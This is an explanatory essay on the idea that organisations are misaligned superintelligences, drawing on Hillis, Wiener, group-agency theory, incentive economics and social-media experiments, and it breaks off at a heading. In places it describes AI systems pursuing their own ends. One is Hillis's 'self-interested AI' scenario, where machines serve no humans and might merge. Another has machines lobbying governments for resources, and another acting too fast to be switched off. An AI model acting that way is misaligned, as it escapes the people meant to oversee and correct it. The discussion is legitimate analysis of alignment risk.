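# Organisations as misaligned superintelligences, and AI as an extension of individual intelligence

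## Where the idea comes from and what its terms mean

In 2019 the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis argued in *The First Machine Intelligences* that corporations and nation states are the first artificial intelligences with goals unlike ours. People built these organisations to serve them, using other people and the information technology available. The organisations have since become able to know, plan and do more than any individual, and in Hillis's view they pursue ends that can conflict with the interests of citizens, shareholders, employees and customers. He meant this literally, and he thought that people who worried about future machines were overlooking an existing case. He also hoped that AI might correct the imbalance between organisations and individuals.

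The word "superintelligence" usually refers to a machine superintelligence, a system built wholly of technology that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hillis extended the word to hybrid superintelligences, by which he meant organisations of people and information technology that outdo any single person. An organisation, in this sense, is a lasting group of people with roles and rules for making decisions, so churches, political parties and charities count as well as companies and governments.

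The two definitions set very different standards. Later in 2019, in a talk titled *Emergences*, Hillis granted that organisations are much more powerful than people in some ways and much weaker in others. That is enough to meet his definition for hybrids, but would not be enough to meet the one for a machine superintelligence. Part of the disagreement over whether a corporation "is" superintelligent arises because writers use different definitions.

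### Wiener's machines of flesh and blood

Hillis started from the ideas of Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Cybernetics is based on feedback, as when a helmsman compares the ship's heading with the course he wants and adjusts the rudder. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on the mathematics of prediction for anti-aircraft fire. Afterwards he refused to do further military work, and he feared that cybernetics would help concentrate power.

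Wiener (1950) brought that fear to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He meant the first edition as a protest against organisations in which every order comes from above and no feedback returns from the people inside them. The 1954 revision is less political, but one of its later chapters builds up to the passage that Hillis used as his epigraph.

Wiener starts from a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a chess-playing computer might be a first step towards machines that evaluate military situations. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, went further in a 1948 newspaper review of Wiener's earlier book. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and work out the most favourable decision. Dubarle thought a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every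 game and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned co-operation.

Wiener thought this machine was far too crude to seize control by itself. He feared that some person or group would use it to tighten their hold on everyone else, and equally that political leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War had already come close to this without a governing machine. They had a mechanical technique, drawn from game theory, in the hands of a "machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy".

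Wiener also worried about people letting machines decide for them. He thought a machine that cannot learn would follow its instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for two hundred pounds through compensation for his son's death at the factory. He compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have decided. He held that whoever hands a choice to either kind of machine remains responsible for the result.

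Wiener then adds that he has been speaking of organisations as well as machines of brass and iron. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings, he argues, it makes no difference that the parts are alive. He calls bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". People who entrust their decisions to them run the same risk as people who entrust them to computers, because in both cases they will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions.

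Wiener's claim is narrower than the one Hillis built on it. Wiener was writing about people who give up their judgement to a computer or a procedure, and he called the djinnee "a unifying figure of speech for a whole corporation". Hillis meant his claim literally, and wrote that "we are not speaking in metaphors" when we ascribe wishes to a country such as China or plans to a company such as General Motors.

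A decade later, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, stated the worry about machines that follow instructions literally in the form that AI researchers still quote. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him by making bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has done exactly what the program required. Speed makes the problem worse. Draughts programs of the time could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training, and a machine that acts faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone knows there is a reason to switch it off. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better make sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

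Researchers now call this the alignment problem. A system is aligned with someone when its goals fit that person's interests, and misaligned when its goals conflict with the interests of the people it ought to serve. A system can be either without having malice, or even a mind. The same definition covers a company, with a bonus scheme in place of the factory's program and salespeople in place of its machinery.

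### Hillis's argument

In the 1980s Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors working in parallel. He describes his interest in AI as part of the broader question of how large numbers of simple things interact to become something more complicated. He had already compared AI to organisations in a short piece, *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015). He wrote there that people designed governments, corporations and charities to serve the common good, but that people are imperfect designers, and an organisation's goals never exactly match its designers' intentions. This did not worry him much, because organisations still serve people, if imperfectly, and without them seven billion people could not eat. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so".

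By 2019 the argument had come to treat organisations themselves as the problem. The full version appeared that year in *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays. The literary agent John Brockman commissioned them from twenty-five people, most of them scientists, with Wiener's book as the common background.

Wiener had described organisations as made of flesh and blood, but Hillis points out that even in Wiener's day no army or corporation could run without telephones, telegraphs, radios and tabulating machines. Today none could run without computer networks and databases. This technology lets the people co-ordinate, so Hillis calls organisations hybrids of people and technology. In *Emergences* he added that corporations could not grow very large before information technology because they could not hold together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in the audience, objected that the East India Company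 had grown large without it. Hillis replied that the company was less tightly coupled than a modern firm. Brooks then gave a better answer, which was that the company did have an information technology in the form of schools that taught uniform handwriting and arithmetic, so that any clerk could replace any other. On that reading, information technology is very old, and organisations are hybrids to varying degrees.

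Hillis then argues that an organisation can know and sense more than a person, carry out more complicated analyses, make more complex plans, and command vastly more resources. His most concrete example is lobbying. A corporation can follow the details of every relevant bill through Congress, which no individual can do, so government responds more and more to corporate pressure. Corporations then use their money to buy more capacity, including more AI, which brings in more money.

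The argument depends more on organisations having goals than on their having great powers. Hillis thinks corporations are probably not conscious, but he claims that they have "true goals in the sense that they direct action". These goals depend partly on what the members want, but also on policies, incentives, culture and habits of procedure. For example, an oil company's leaders and staff may all care about the environment, yet its incentive structure may still lead it to compromise environmental safety for the sake of earnings. An employee who bends a rule to help someone acts out of real empathy, but the empathy is the employee's own and shows little about the organisation's goals. Hillis noted in his talk that such bending gets harder as companies write their policies into software. He also recalls complimenting a chief executive on a contribution to humanitarian relief. The man replied,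 without irony, that the company meant to do more of it "to make our brand more likeable".

The oil company shows that an organisation can produce a result its members dislike, but a side effect is not necessarily a goal. The same is true of another of Hillis's examples, the conspiracy groups that flourished on Facebook without anyone at the company having decided that they should. He gives better evidence in the talk when he remarks that founders, shareholders and heads of state try to change the organisations they nominally run, and the organisations carry on much as before. An end that survives such interference does look like a goal. It is usually called an emergent goal, meaning an end that an organisation's behaviour consistently serves even if no member chose it. But Hillis's only evidence that these interventions have so little effect is that leaders complain they cannot do what people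 expect of them.

The last step in the argument concerns who keeps these actors in order. States do this at present, each claiming authority and a monopoly of force within its territory and recognising only other states as peers. Dividing authority by territory made sense when most actors were people who spent their lives in one country. It works less well for people who travel, emigrate or flee. Multinational corporations operate in many countries but rely on states to settle their disputes, and different states settle the same dispute differently. Hillis argues that machine superintelligences would fit this system even less well, since they need not depend on physical resources in any particular country.

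Others have had parts of this idea. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) included, among its possible routes to superhuman intelligence, large computer networks that might "wake up" together with their users. The political theorist David Runciman later devoted a book to the comparison, *The Handover: How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023). Hillis's contribution was to ask what happens when the old superintelligences meet the new ones.

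### How the new superintelligences might relate to the old

Hillis says that he can imagine "at least four scenarios". They differ in whom the machines answer to.

In the state/AI scenario, nation states control the machine superintelligences. American and Chinese systems compete for resources on behalf of their countries, much as large companies act as "corporate citizens" today. Each state supplies its machines with what they need and may try to stop rivals from developing on its territory. The machines could also influence their governments to give them a larger share of the state's resources. Hillis found this scenario plausible, but in 2019 he did not think the world was heading towards it.

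He thought the world was heading for the corporate/AI scenario, because for-profit companies controlled the most powerful and fastest-improving systems. He named Google as the probable leader, with Amazon, Baidu, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and IBM perhaps not far behind. In this scenario, each company would build its own machine intelligence behind its own firewall and give it goals that matched the company's. States would fall behind and come to depend on companies for their AI, until the balance of power shifted from states to companies.

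Hillis suspects that people fear the self-interested AI scenario most. In it, the machines serve neither people nor organisations, and they might merge into one, since nothing technical requires them to stay separate. Such a system might see people as no more than "ants at a picnic", or as useful tools. Its serious competitors would be corporations, religions and states. Hillis thinks this future is the hardest to picture, because a machine intelligence might be too alien for people to recognise. He does not rule out that one already exists.

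In the hopeful scenario, which may be called the extension scenario, AI serves people and gives individuals capacities that only corporations and states have now.

In the corporate scenario, the engineers succeed in building machines that do what their owners intend. If the owner is a corporation whose goals have drifted from the interests of the people around it, a perfectly obedient machine makes things worse for those people. The term "aligned" is therefore of little use unless one specifies whom the system is aligned with.

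Two more terms help to keep track of this. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions: it may search for information, run a program, send a message or make a purchase, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Lawyers and economists use "agent" more broadly, for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and they call that other person or body the principal. A house seller is the principal of the estate agent. With software the principal is easy to mistake. An AI agent that handles complaints may talk to customers all day, but its principal is the company that installed it. (Philosophers, for their part, call a group that forms aims and acts on them a group agent, which is close to what Hillis has in mind.)

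### Where the positions divide

Whether Hillis's fear or his hope is the better guide turns on four questions:

1. Can people steer the organisations they have built? Hillis holds that no individual can control one, by appeal to a principle of cybernetics known as Ashby's law. Yet he also told his audience that people are not powerless, and that building safeguards into corporations ought to be easier than building them into machines that do not exist.
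2. Who gains most from AI? A model that helps a tenant to understand one lease can help a landlord to manage ten thousand.
3. Whose interests does a personal AI serve? A personal AI acts for one individual, as an adviser or as an agent. That person is its principal in name, but a company trained it and usually runs it, and the company has principals of its own.
4. Is widely shared power safe? If everyone could plan and act with the capacity of a large organisation, so could people who wish to do harm, and people who mean well would still get in one another's way.

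## The case that organisations already pursue goals of their own

Hillis's argument depends on organisations having goals of their own, and his evidence for this was mostly leaders' complaints about how little they can change. Philosophers and economists have made the case better, usually without AI in mind. Philosophers have explained how a group can hold a judgement that its members reject, and economists have explained why an organisation's behaviour drifts from the interests of the people it ought to serve.

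### What makes a group an agent

In *Group agency*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2011) argue that group agents really exist, over and above the individuals who compose them. They set out what anything must do to count as an agent, then point to groups that do it. Their argument does not rely on a collective soul or a shared consciousness.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. An airline that forecasts demand, sets a profit target and buys or sells aircraft accordingly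 arguably meets them too.

Many groups fail the test. The pedestrians on a street have no common beliefs or goals, and we learn nothing about them by pretending that they do. Even workers on strike may not qualify, because each worker's own reasons can explain what the strikers do together. A group can still be an agent if its members fight over what it should do, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense only as the pursuit of some aim.

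One objection is that organisations have goals only as a figure of speech. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that when we ascribe a belief to a group, we indirectly ascribe it to its members. Saying that the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that most workers are. On this view, "General Motors wants to sell more trucks" is shorthand for what its managers want, and Hillis was wrong to claim he was not speaking metaphorically.

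List replies that social scientists cannot do without the supposed metaphor. Economists explain what firms do by treating each one as a single agent that maximises profit. One school of international relations treats states in the same way, and analysts modelled the Cold War as a game between two players. List thinks that if our best explanation of a thing's behaviour requires it to have a certain property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it does. We believe in gravity on the same grounds. But the reply depends on these theories, and both are simplifications that many social scientists dispute. A better answer to Quinton would be a case where the group's judgement conflicts with its members' judgements and so cannot be a summary of them.

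### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should pay to repair a chemical plant. They agree that it should pay if the plant is dangerous and the repair would work, and not otherwise.

| | The plant is dangerous | A repair would work | Both hold, so pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
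| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board accepts that the plant is dangerous (*p*) and that a repair would work (*q*), but rejects "*p* and *q*". This happens because different majorities support the two premises, and only Director A belongs to both.

If the board votes directly on whether to pay, it refuses, but no reason for refusing has majority support. If it votes on the premises instead and accepts the conclusion that follows, it pays for a repair that two of the three directors oppose.

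Lawyers first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, showed that it is much more general and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of his examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each point has a majority of two to one. If the company decides by majority vote on each point, it will make the sacrifice against the wishes of every member. Quinton's shorthand does not fit this case, because no member holds the judgement that the group has reached.

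Pettit argues that premises accumulate over time even in groups that vote only on the final question and never list them, as a sceptic could say most boards do. He imagines a political party that resolves in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending. One member wants more for defence and less for everything else, and another wants the reverse. Neither would raise taxes. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget adds up, but the three majority votes commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes.

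A party that did this regularly would be ridiculed, and a company that did it would soon have trouble with its bank. So any group with a lasting purpose is under pressure to let its past decisions govern its next one, even where most members would now vote the other way. It can sometimes reverse an old decision, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on its word. Pettit calls this deference to past decisions collectivising reason. The members give up some control over the group's conclusions so that the group is consistent enough to act.

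A cleverer voting rule does not remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements on logically connected questions can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of views that the members may hold
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements
- give every member equal weight
- settle each question purely by what members think about that question, and in the same way for every question

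The group has to give up one of these conditions. A dictator would secure consistency, and so would requiring a large enough majority, although a group with that requirement would often fail to decide anything. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition, so that the group's view on one question may depend on its views on others, which is roughly how we expect a rational person to think.

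The theory does assume that members vote honestly. Director B believes that the plant is dangerous but does not want to pay. If B knows that the board will reason from its premises, B can vote that the plant is safe. The board then finds, by two votes to one, that the plant is safe and refuses to pay. An observer who assumed that the company was reasoning sincerely would misunderstand the decision. This weakens the idea of a group mind that works independently of its members, but it is not very reassuring, because the company now officially believes that its plant is safe while two of its three directors believe the opposite.

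Real dilemmas also provide some evidence. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looked at the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish their votes and reasons. An earlier catalogue listed 146 dilemmas in the Court's decisions between 1946 and 2010. The study needed a rarer kind of case, where a majority agreed on a reason for the decision but split over the premises beneath it. The researchers found 16 and had usable citations for 14. They then used an AI model to classify how later judges had cited each part of the decision. The researchers argued that if people treat the Court as a rational agent in its own right, later judges should give the official opinion's premise the same authority as the reason it supports.

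Later judges treated the majority's reason more favourably than the official premise in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. The gap was small, and with 14 cases the result is only suggestive, but it is evidence against the view that people automatically credit a court with a coherent mind. Judges who can see how many votes a reason received take that into account. Outsiders who deal with a company can seldom do this, because they do not see how its directors voted and must respond to the company's position as a whole.

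Both objections challenge the claim that a group's judgements cannot be reduced to those of its members. Hillis needs only the weaker claim that an organisation can have emergent goals, which is possible even if every step towards those goals can be traced to somebody's vote.

### Social hardware and artificial persons

If agency depends on what a system does, what it is made of should not matter much. List concludes that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. A company takes in information from many sources, combines it under fixed procedures, updates its view and acts, and its people carry out the procedures.

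List acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since whatever a group does depends on what its members do, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. He also argues that a system can have goals without being able to reason about right and wrong. He would therefore allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes work only if their makers build in a capacity for moral reasoning, or if somebody else has agreed to take on the liability.

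In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List and Pettit think the law should have treated the company itself as responsible. The case illustrates why liability matters for companies, because an organisation can do serious damage that does not trace back to any one person's decision. It is not an example of a company with a bad goal, since nobody thinks the company meant to sink the ferry.

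Runciman reaches a similar position through the history of political thought. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels, like a watch. He called the state an "artificial man", larger and stronger than the people who build it for their protection. Runciman takes the comparison seriously but not quite literally, since we cannot touch a state as we can a robot, and Hobbes never claimed it was intelligent. Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than their members, and he designed a state that would work even with a fool in charge.

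For Runciman, what sets the state apart is its power to act. Its decisions may be no wiser than ours, but they have effects on a scale that no individual can match. He describes the state as an artificial person in the old sense of *persona*, a mask. What an official says through the mask binds the state, even after the official has gone home or died. Corporations work in the same way. His view is a useful corrective to Hillis, who did not separate the claim that organisations think better than people from the claim that they have aims of their own. An organisation could be no cleverer than its members and still commit millions of them to a course that few of them would choose.

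Runciman adds that modern states and corporations are replicable. Earlier empires and churches were powerful too, but their institutions were hard to transplant. Modern states and corporations work in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. They also work regardless of which people are involved, which he regards as their most robot-like quality.

### How an organisation's goals drift from people's

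A group agent could have excellent aims, so none of this yet shows that organisations pursue the wrong goals. The argument that their goals diverge from ours relies on four mechanisms, some of which support the idea of a goal that nobody chose more strongly than others.

Delegation is the most familiar explanation. Shareholders cannot run a large company themselves, so they appoint managers, who have interests of their own. If a manager who owns 5% of a company spends £100,000 of its money on a grander office, he gets the whole office but bears only £5,000 of the cost. Owners can in principle correct for this by tying pay to whatever gives information about the manager's effort, but they often fail to. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies, which nearly all make large profits when the oil price rises, however good their managers are. A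 sensible contract would compare each chief executive with rivals in the same industry, but many bonuses are not set this way. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan blamed this on poor governance in firms with many scattered shareholders. Delegation explains why a company may fail its owners, but the goals the company then serves are those of an individual manager.

A less obvious problem arises when organisations reward what they can measure. The standard analysis is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom. Most earlier models of incentive pay gave the employee a single task, so the only question was how strong the incentive should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

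The simplest version has two tasks. The employee puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure, such as making sales, and effort *t*₂ into one that it cannot, such as giving honest advice. The employer pays a wage

*w* = *β* + *αt*₁

where *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the bonus for each unit of measured effort. The employee raises *t*₁ until one more unit would cost as much trouble as the bonus is worth. Nothing rewards *t*₂, so the employee gives only as much of it as he or she is willing to give for its own sake.

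Now let the employer raise *α*. Measured effort goes up. If the two tasks compete for the same hours and attention, unmeasured effort goes down. Write *k* for the amount of *t*₂ that the employer loses with each extra unit of *t*₁, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for what one more unit of each is worth to the employer. For an employee who does not mind risk, the best bonus is

*α* = *b*₁ − *kb*₂

An employer who thinks only about sales would set the bonus at *b*₁. The bonus should be lower, because it draws some effort away from honest advice. With *b*₁ = 10, *b*₂ = 8 and *k* = ½, it should be 6. If *k* is 1 and honest advice is worth as much as sales, there should be no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom could therefore explain why many employers pay a flat wage even when they have good measures of output and staff who would respond strongly to incentives, which had puzzled economists.

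The Acton Institute's *Help people not banks* (2016) describes how Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales quotas, "sold" new products to existing customers without their knowledge. One former employee reported daily threats of dismissal for missing the quota. The bank could count the products sold more easily than it could tell whether customers wanted them.

The model also implies that a bonus can be best for the bank even when it leads to advice that hurts customers, which matters more for Hillis's argument than bad bonus schemes do. The term *b*₂ is the value to the employer of honest advice, so if bad advice hurts customers but costs the bank little, *b*₂ is small and the bank's best bonus is close to the full *b*₁. A measured target can therefore do harm either because its designers overlooked something they care about themselves, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory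 did, or because it gives them exactly what they want at other people's expense.

Selection could produce a goal that no one had in mind. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that firms can look as if they maximise profit without trying to. If a hundred firms follow different policies out of habit or guesswork, those that lose money will close, and the survivors will be the firms whose policies happened to be profitable. Others then copy them. The surviving firms would look devoted to profit even if none of their founders had cared about it. Runciman's point about replication supports this argument, because selection needs successful forms to spread.

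At Hillis's 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested from the audience that such goals change with an organisation's size. A small restaurant tries to make money for its owners and to survive. A large chain can also try to control its surroundings by influencing the rules for restaurants and advertising to shape what customers want. Axelrod thought large companies seek this control for both stability and further growth.

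Of the four mechanisms, selection comes closest to what Hillis means by an emergent goal, but its strength varies a great deal. It is strong among restaurants, which often fail, and much weaker for states, which seldom disappear, or for a company with a secure monopoly. Selection also does not make organisations immortal. The psychologist Alison Gopnik remarked in the same discussion that companies seem to have a fairly predictable lifespan.

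Software makes it harder for staff to soften an organisation's goals, whatever they are, as Hillis noted of company policies. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described the same change in public administration in 2002. Officials who once judged cases face to face began filling in screens, and then stopped taking part in routine decisions, such as those on fines and student grants. Their discretion passed to the people who designed the system.

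Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, showed how much had depended on that discretion. It looked for people who had claimed more in benefits than their income allowed. Where it lacked detailed records, it spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and would receive a demand for repayment. Under the older system, staff would often have checked with the employer. Robodebt left recipients to prove the debt wrong, and it pursued hundreds of thousands of people before the government conceded that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. Ministers and senior officials set the aim of saving money, and the software removed many of the junior staff who might have noticed that the sums were absurd.

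### Social media as a test

Social media companies are a good place to look for these mechanisms, because researchers can compare what a platform shows people with what they would otherwise have seen. Hillis blamed Facebook's business model for the conspiracy groups that flourished there. Facebook depends on advertising, so it gains when people spend more time on the site. Its ranking system predicts which posts a user will click on, comment on or share, and puts those near the top. In the multitask model, engagement is the measured task, and whether users are later glad they saw a post is the unmeasured one.

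In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's personalised timeline with a chronological one, in an audit published in 2025. They recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the tweets at the top of each user's personalised timeline and the latest tweets from the accounts the user followed, which a purely chronological timeline would have shown. For both sets, participants reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

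Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers reported that the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, since the platform rewarded what it could count and gave people more of something they did not say they wanted.

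The gap was limited, however. Across all tweets, political or not, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but people also saw less criticism of their own side, so a platform that gave users exactly what they asked for might make them more comfortable without making them better informed.

In an experiment published in 2023, Andrew Guess and other academic researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to study the effects of the feed during the 2020 US election. They took about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and, for three months, gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Those users spent much less time on Facebook, which is good evidence that the ranking serves engagement. The share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half. But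 political content rose by about 15%, and content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, so the usual ranking had been limiting some of the worst material. The change had no detectable effect on users' polarisation or political knowledge.

Two companion experiments had similar results. In one, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. The participants saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and learned less about current events, but their political opinions did not measurably change. In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants. Those users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including hostility to opponents and belief in false claims.

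These results count against the popular story that Facebook's algorithm polarised America, but less decisively than they seem to. Three months is a short time to undo years of habit, and each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people while their friends kept the old one. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also noted in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the "normal" feed in the comparison was less prone to spreading misinformation than usual. The experiments give Hillis firm evidence that the feed pursues engagement, but little evidence that it changed people's politics.

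The best evidence on whether engagement is an emergent goal comes from inside Facebook. In 2018 the company changed its ranking to give more weight to comments and reshares, with the stated aim of bringing friends and family closer together. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found the change was making the site angrier. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. The company did this for posts on civic matters and health, but according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if it would materially reduce the interaction that the 2018 change was meant to increase. So the engagement target was chosen by a known person, who could have changed it and decided not to. Nobody intended the anger, but the employees who knew how to reduce it could do so only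 where the company would lose little.

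## The case that organisations are not superintelligent and mostly serve people

Facebook's engagement target is good evidence that an organisation can pursue a goal at its users' expense, but it doesn't show that Facebook is superintelligent or that organisations do more harm than good. Some AI researchers think organisations are not nearly intelligent enough for us to learn much about machines from Hillis's comparison. At Hillis's 2019 talk, Alison Gopnik objected instead that people's lives have become much better since states and corporations spread.

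### Work that divides and work that does not

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the dangers of machine superintelligence, argues that corporations are not superintelligent in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital. In his view, a corporation far outdoes any individual at work that many people can share, but otherwise does about as well as its best employee. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different teams design and test the wings, engines and controls. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player and have that person play. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, and he won.

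Most jobs are a mixture. Computer engineers use a formula named after Gene Amdahl to work out how much extra workers can help. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers split the rest evenly, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of a job is sequential, ten workers are about five times as fast as one, and a hundred are about nine times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the job go more than ten times as fast.

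Amdahl's formula overestimates the benefit of adding workers, because it assumes that they never need to talk to each other. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. That makes 10 pairs in a team of five, 1,225 in a department of fifty and almost five billion in a company of 100,000. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, used this arithmetic to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Companies use hierarchies to reduce the number of connections. If everyone but the chief executive reports to one manager, 100,000 people need only 99,999 reporting lines. But news from the shop floor may then pass through five managers before it reaches someone who can act on it. If each manager passes on nine-tenths of what matters, only 59% reaches that person.

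When a task can't be split, a group can still have everyone try it and keep the best attempt. Robert Miles modelled this with simple statistics in his AI safety video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (2018). Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten people's ideas will average about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, which do not fit the spread he assumes, but the pattern is the same.) If everyone on Earth contributed an idea, the best would average only about 228.

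Even this is optimistic, as Miles points out, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, but it won the game. If a junior member of a human team had suggested that move, the captain would probably have rejected it.

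Organisations are also slow. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, imagines someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee may react at once, but no faster than anyone else would. Target's own intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken years to work out. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control corporations.

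The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than people, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform every existing mind or group across many general fields. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective kind, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity. Strictly speaking, no organisation today is even a collective superintelligence, because it would have to vastly outperform all existing groups, which include today's organisations.

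Yudkowsky also asks whether an outsider can see a better way to reach the agent's goals. When a modern chess program makes a strange move, a grandmaster should assume that the move has some merit he has missed. People don't make the same assumption about companies. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* noted that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known about the mistake for years. But someone replied that this kind of efficiency is relative, since a company can make blunders that are obvious to professional investors and still outmanoeuvre its customers.

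### Whether the computers count

These limits apply to groups of people, whereas Hillis's hybrids include machines. Sebastian Benthall raised this point in 2012 in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, posted on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI and rationality. He counted an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which a system repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Benthall argued that many organisations already outdo individuals and work hard to become cleverer, so anyone who fears an unfriendly machine should also worry about an unfriendly organisation.

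He had put this to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Muehlhauser replied that a superintelligence has to match or beat people at just about every skill, including social manipulation and composing music. Some organisations are better than most people at digging oil wells, but none is better at everything. Organisations also depend on human brains, which are limited by the size of the skull, while an AI could fill a warehouse.

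Benthall answered that only the skills an organisation needs for its goals should count, so an oil company's inability to write a symphony is irrelevant. This standard is too weak, because a pocket calculator has every skill its purpose requires and does arithmetic better than anyone, but nobody calls it a superintelligence.

His other, better answer was that organisations already own warehouses full of computers and can raise money to buy more and to pay for AI research. AlphaGo belonged to Google, so a corporation did eventually beat the best human Go players, which Yudkowsky's imaginary company of 2010 could not have done. Miles explicitly leaves out corporations that use AI, to keep his comparison simple. That is reasonable for showing how a machine superintelligence would differ from a group of people, but it omits the part of the organisation that Hillis thought was changing the balance.

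Organisations have had the money and the motive to make themselves cleverer for centuries, yet none has had an intelligence explosion. Arbital's explanation is that people do almost all of a corporation's thinking, and the corporation cannot redesign their brains. When it tries to improve its procedures, its own rules often slow it down. Very few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. This explanation holds only while people do most of the thinking.

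### Measuring the intelligence of groups

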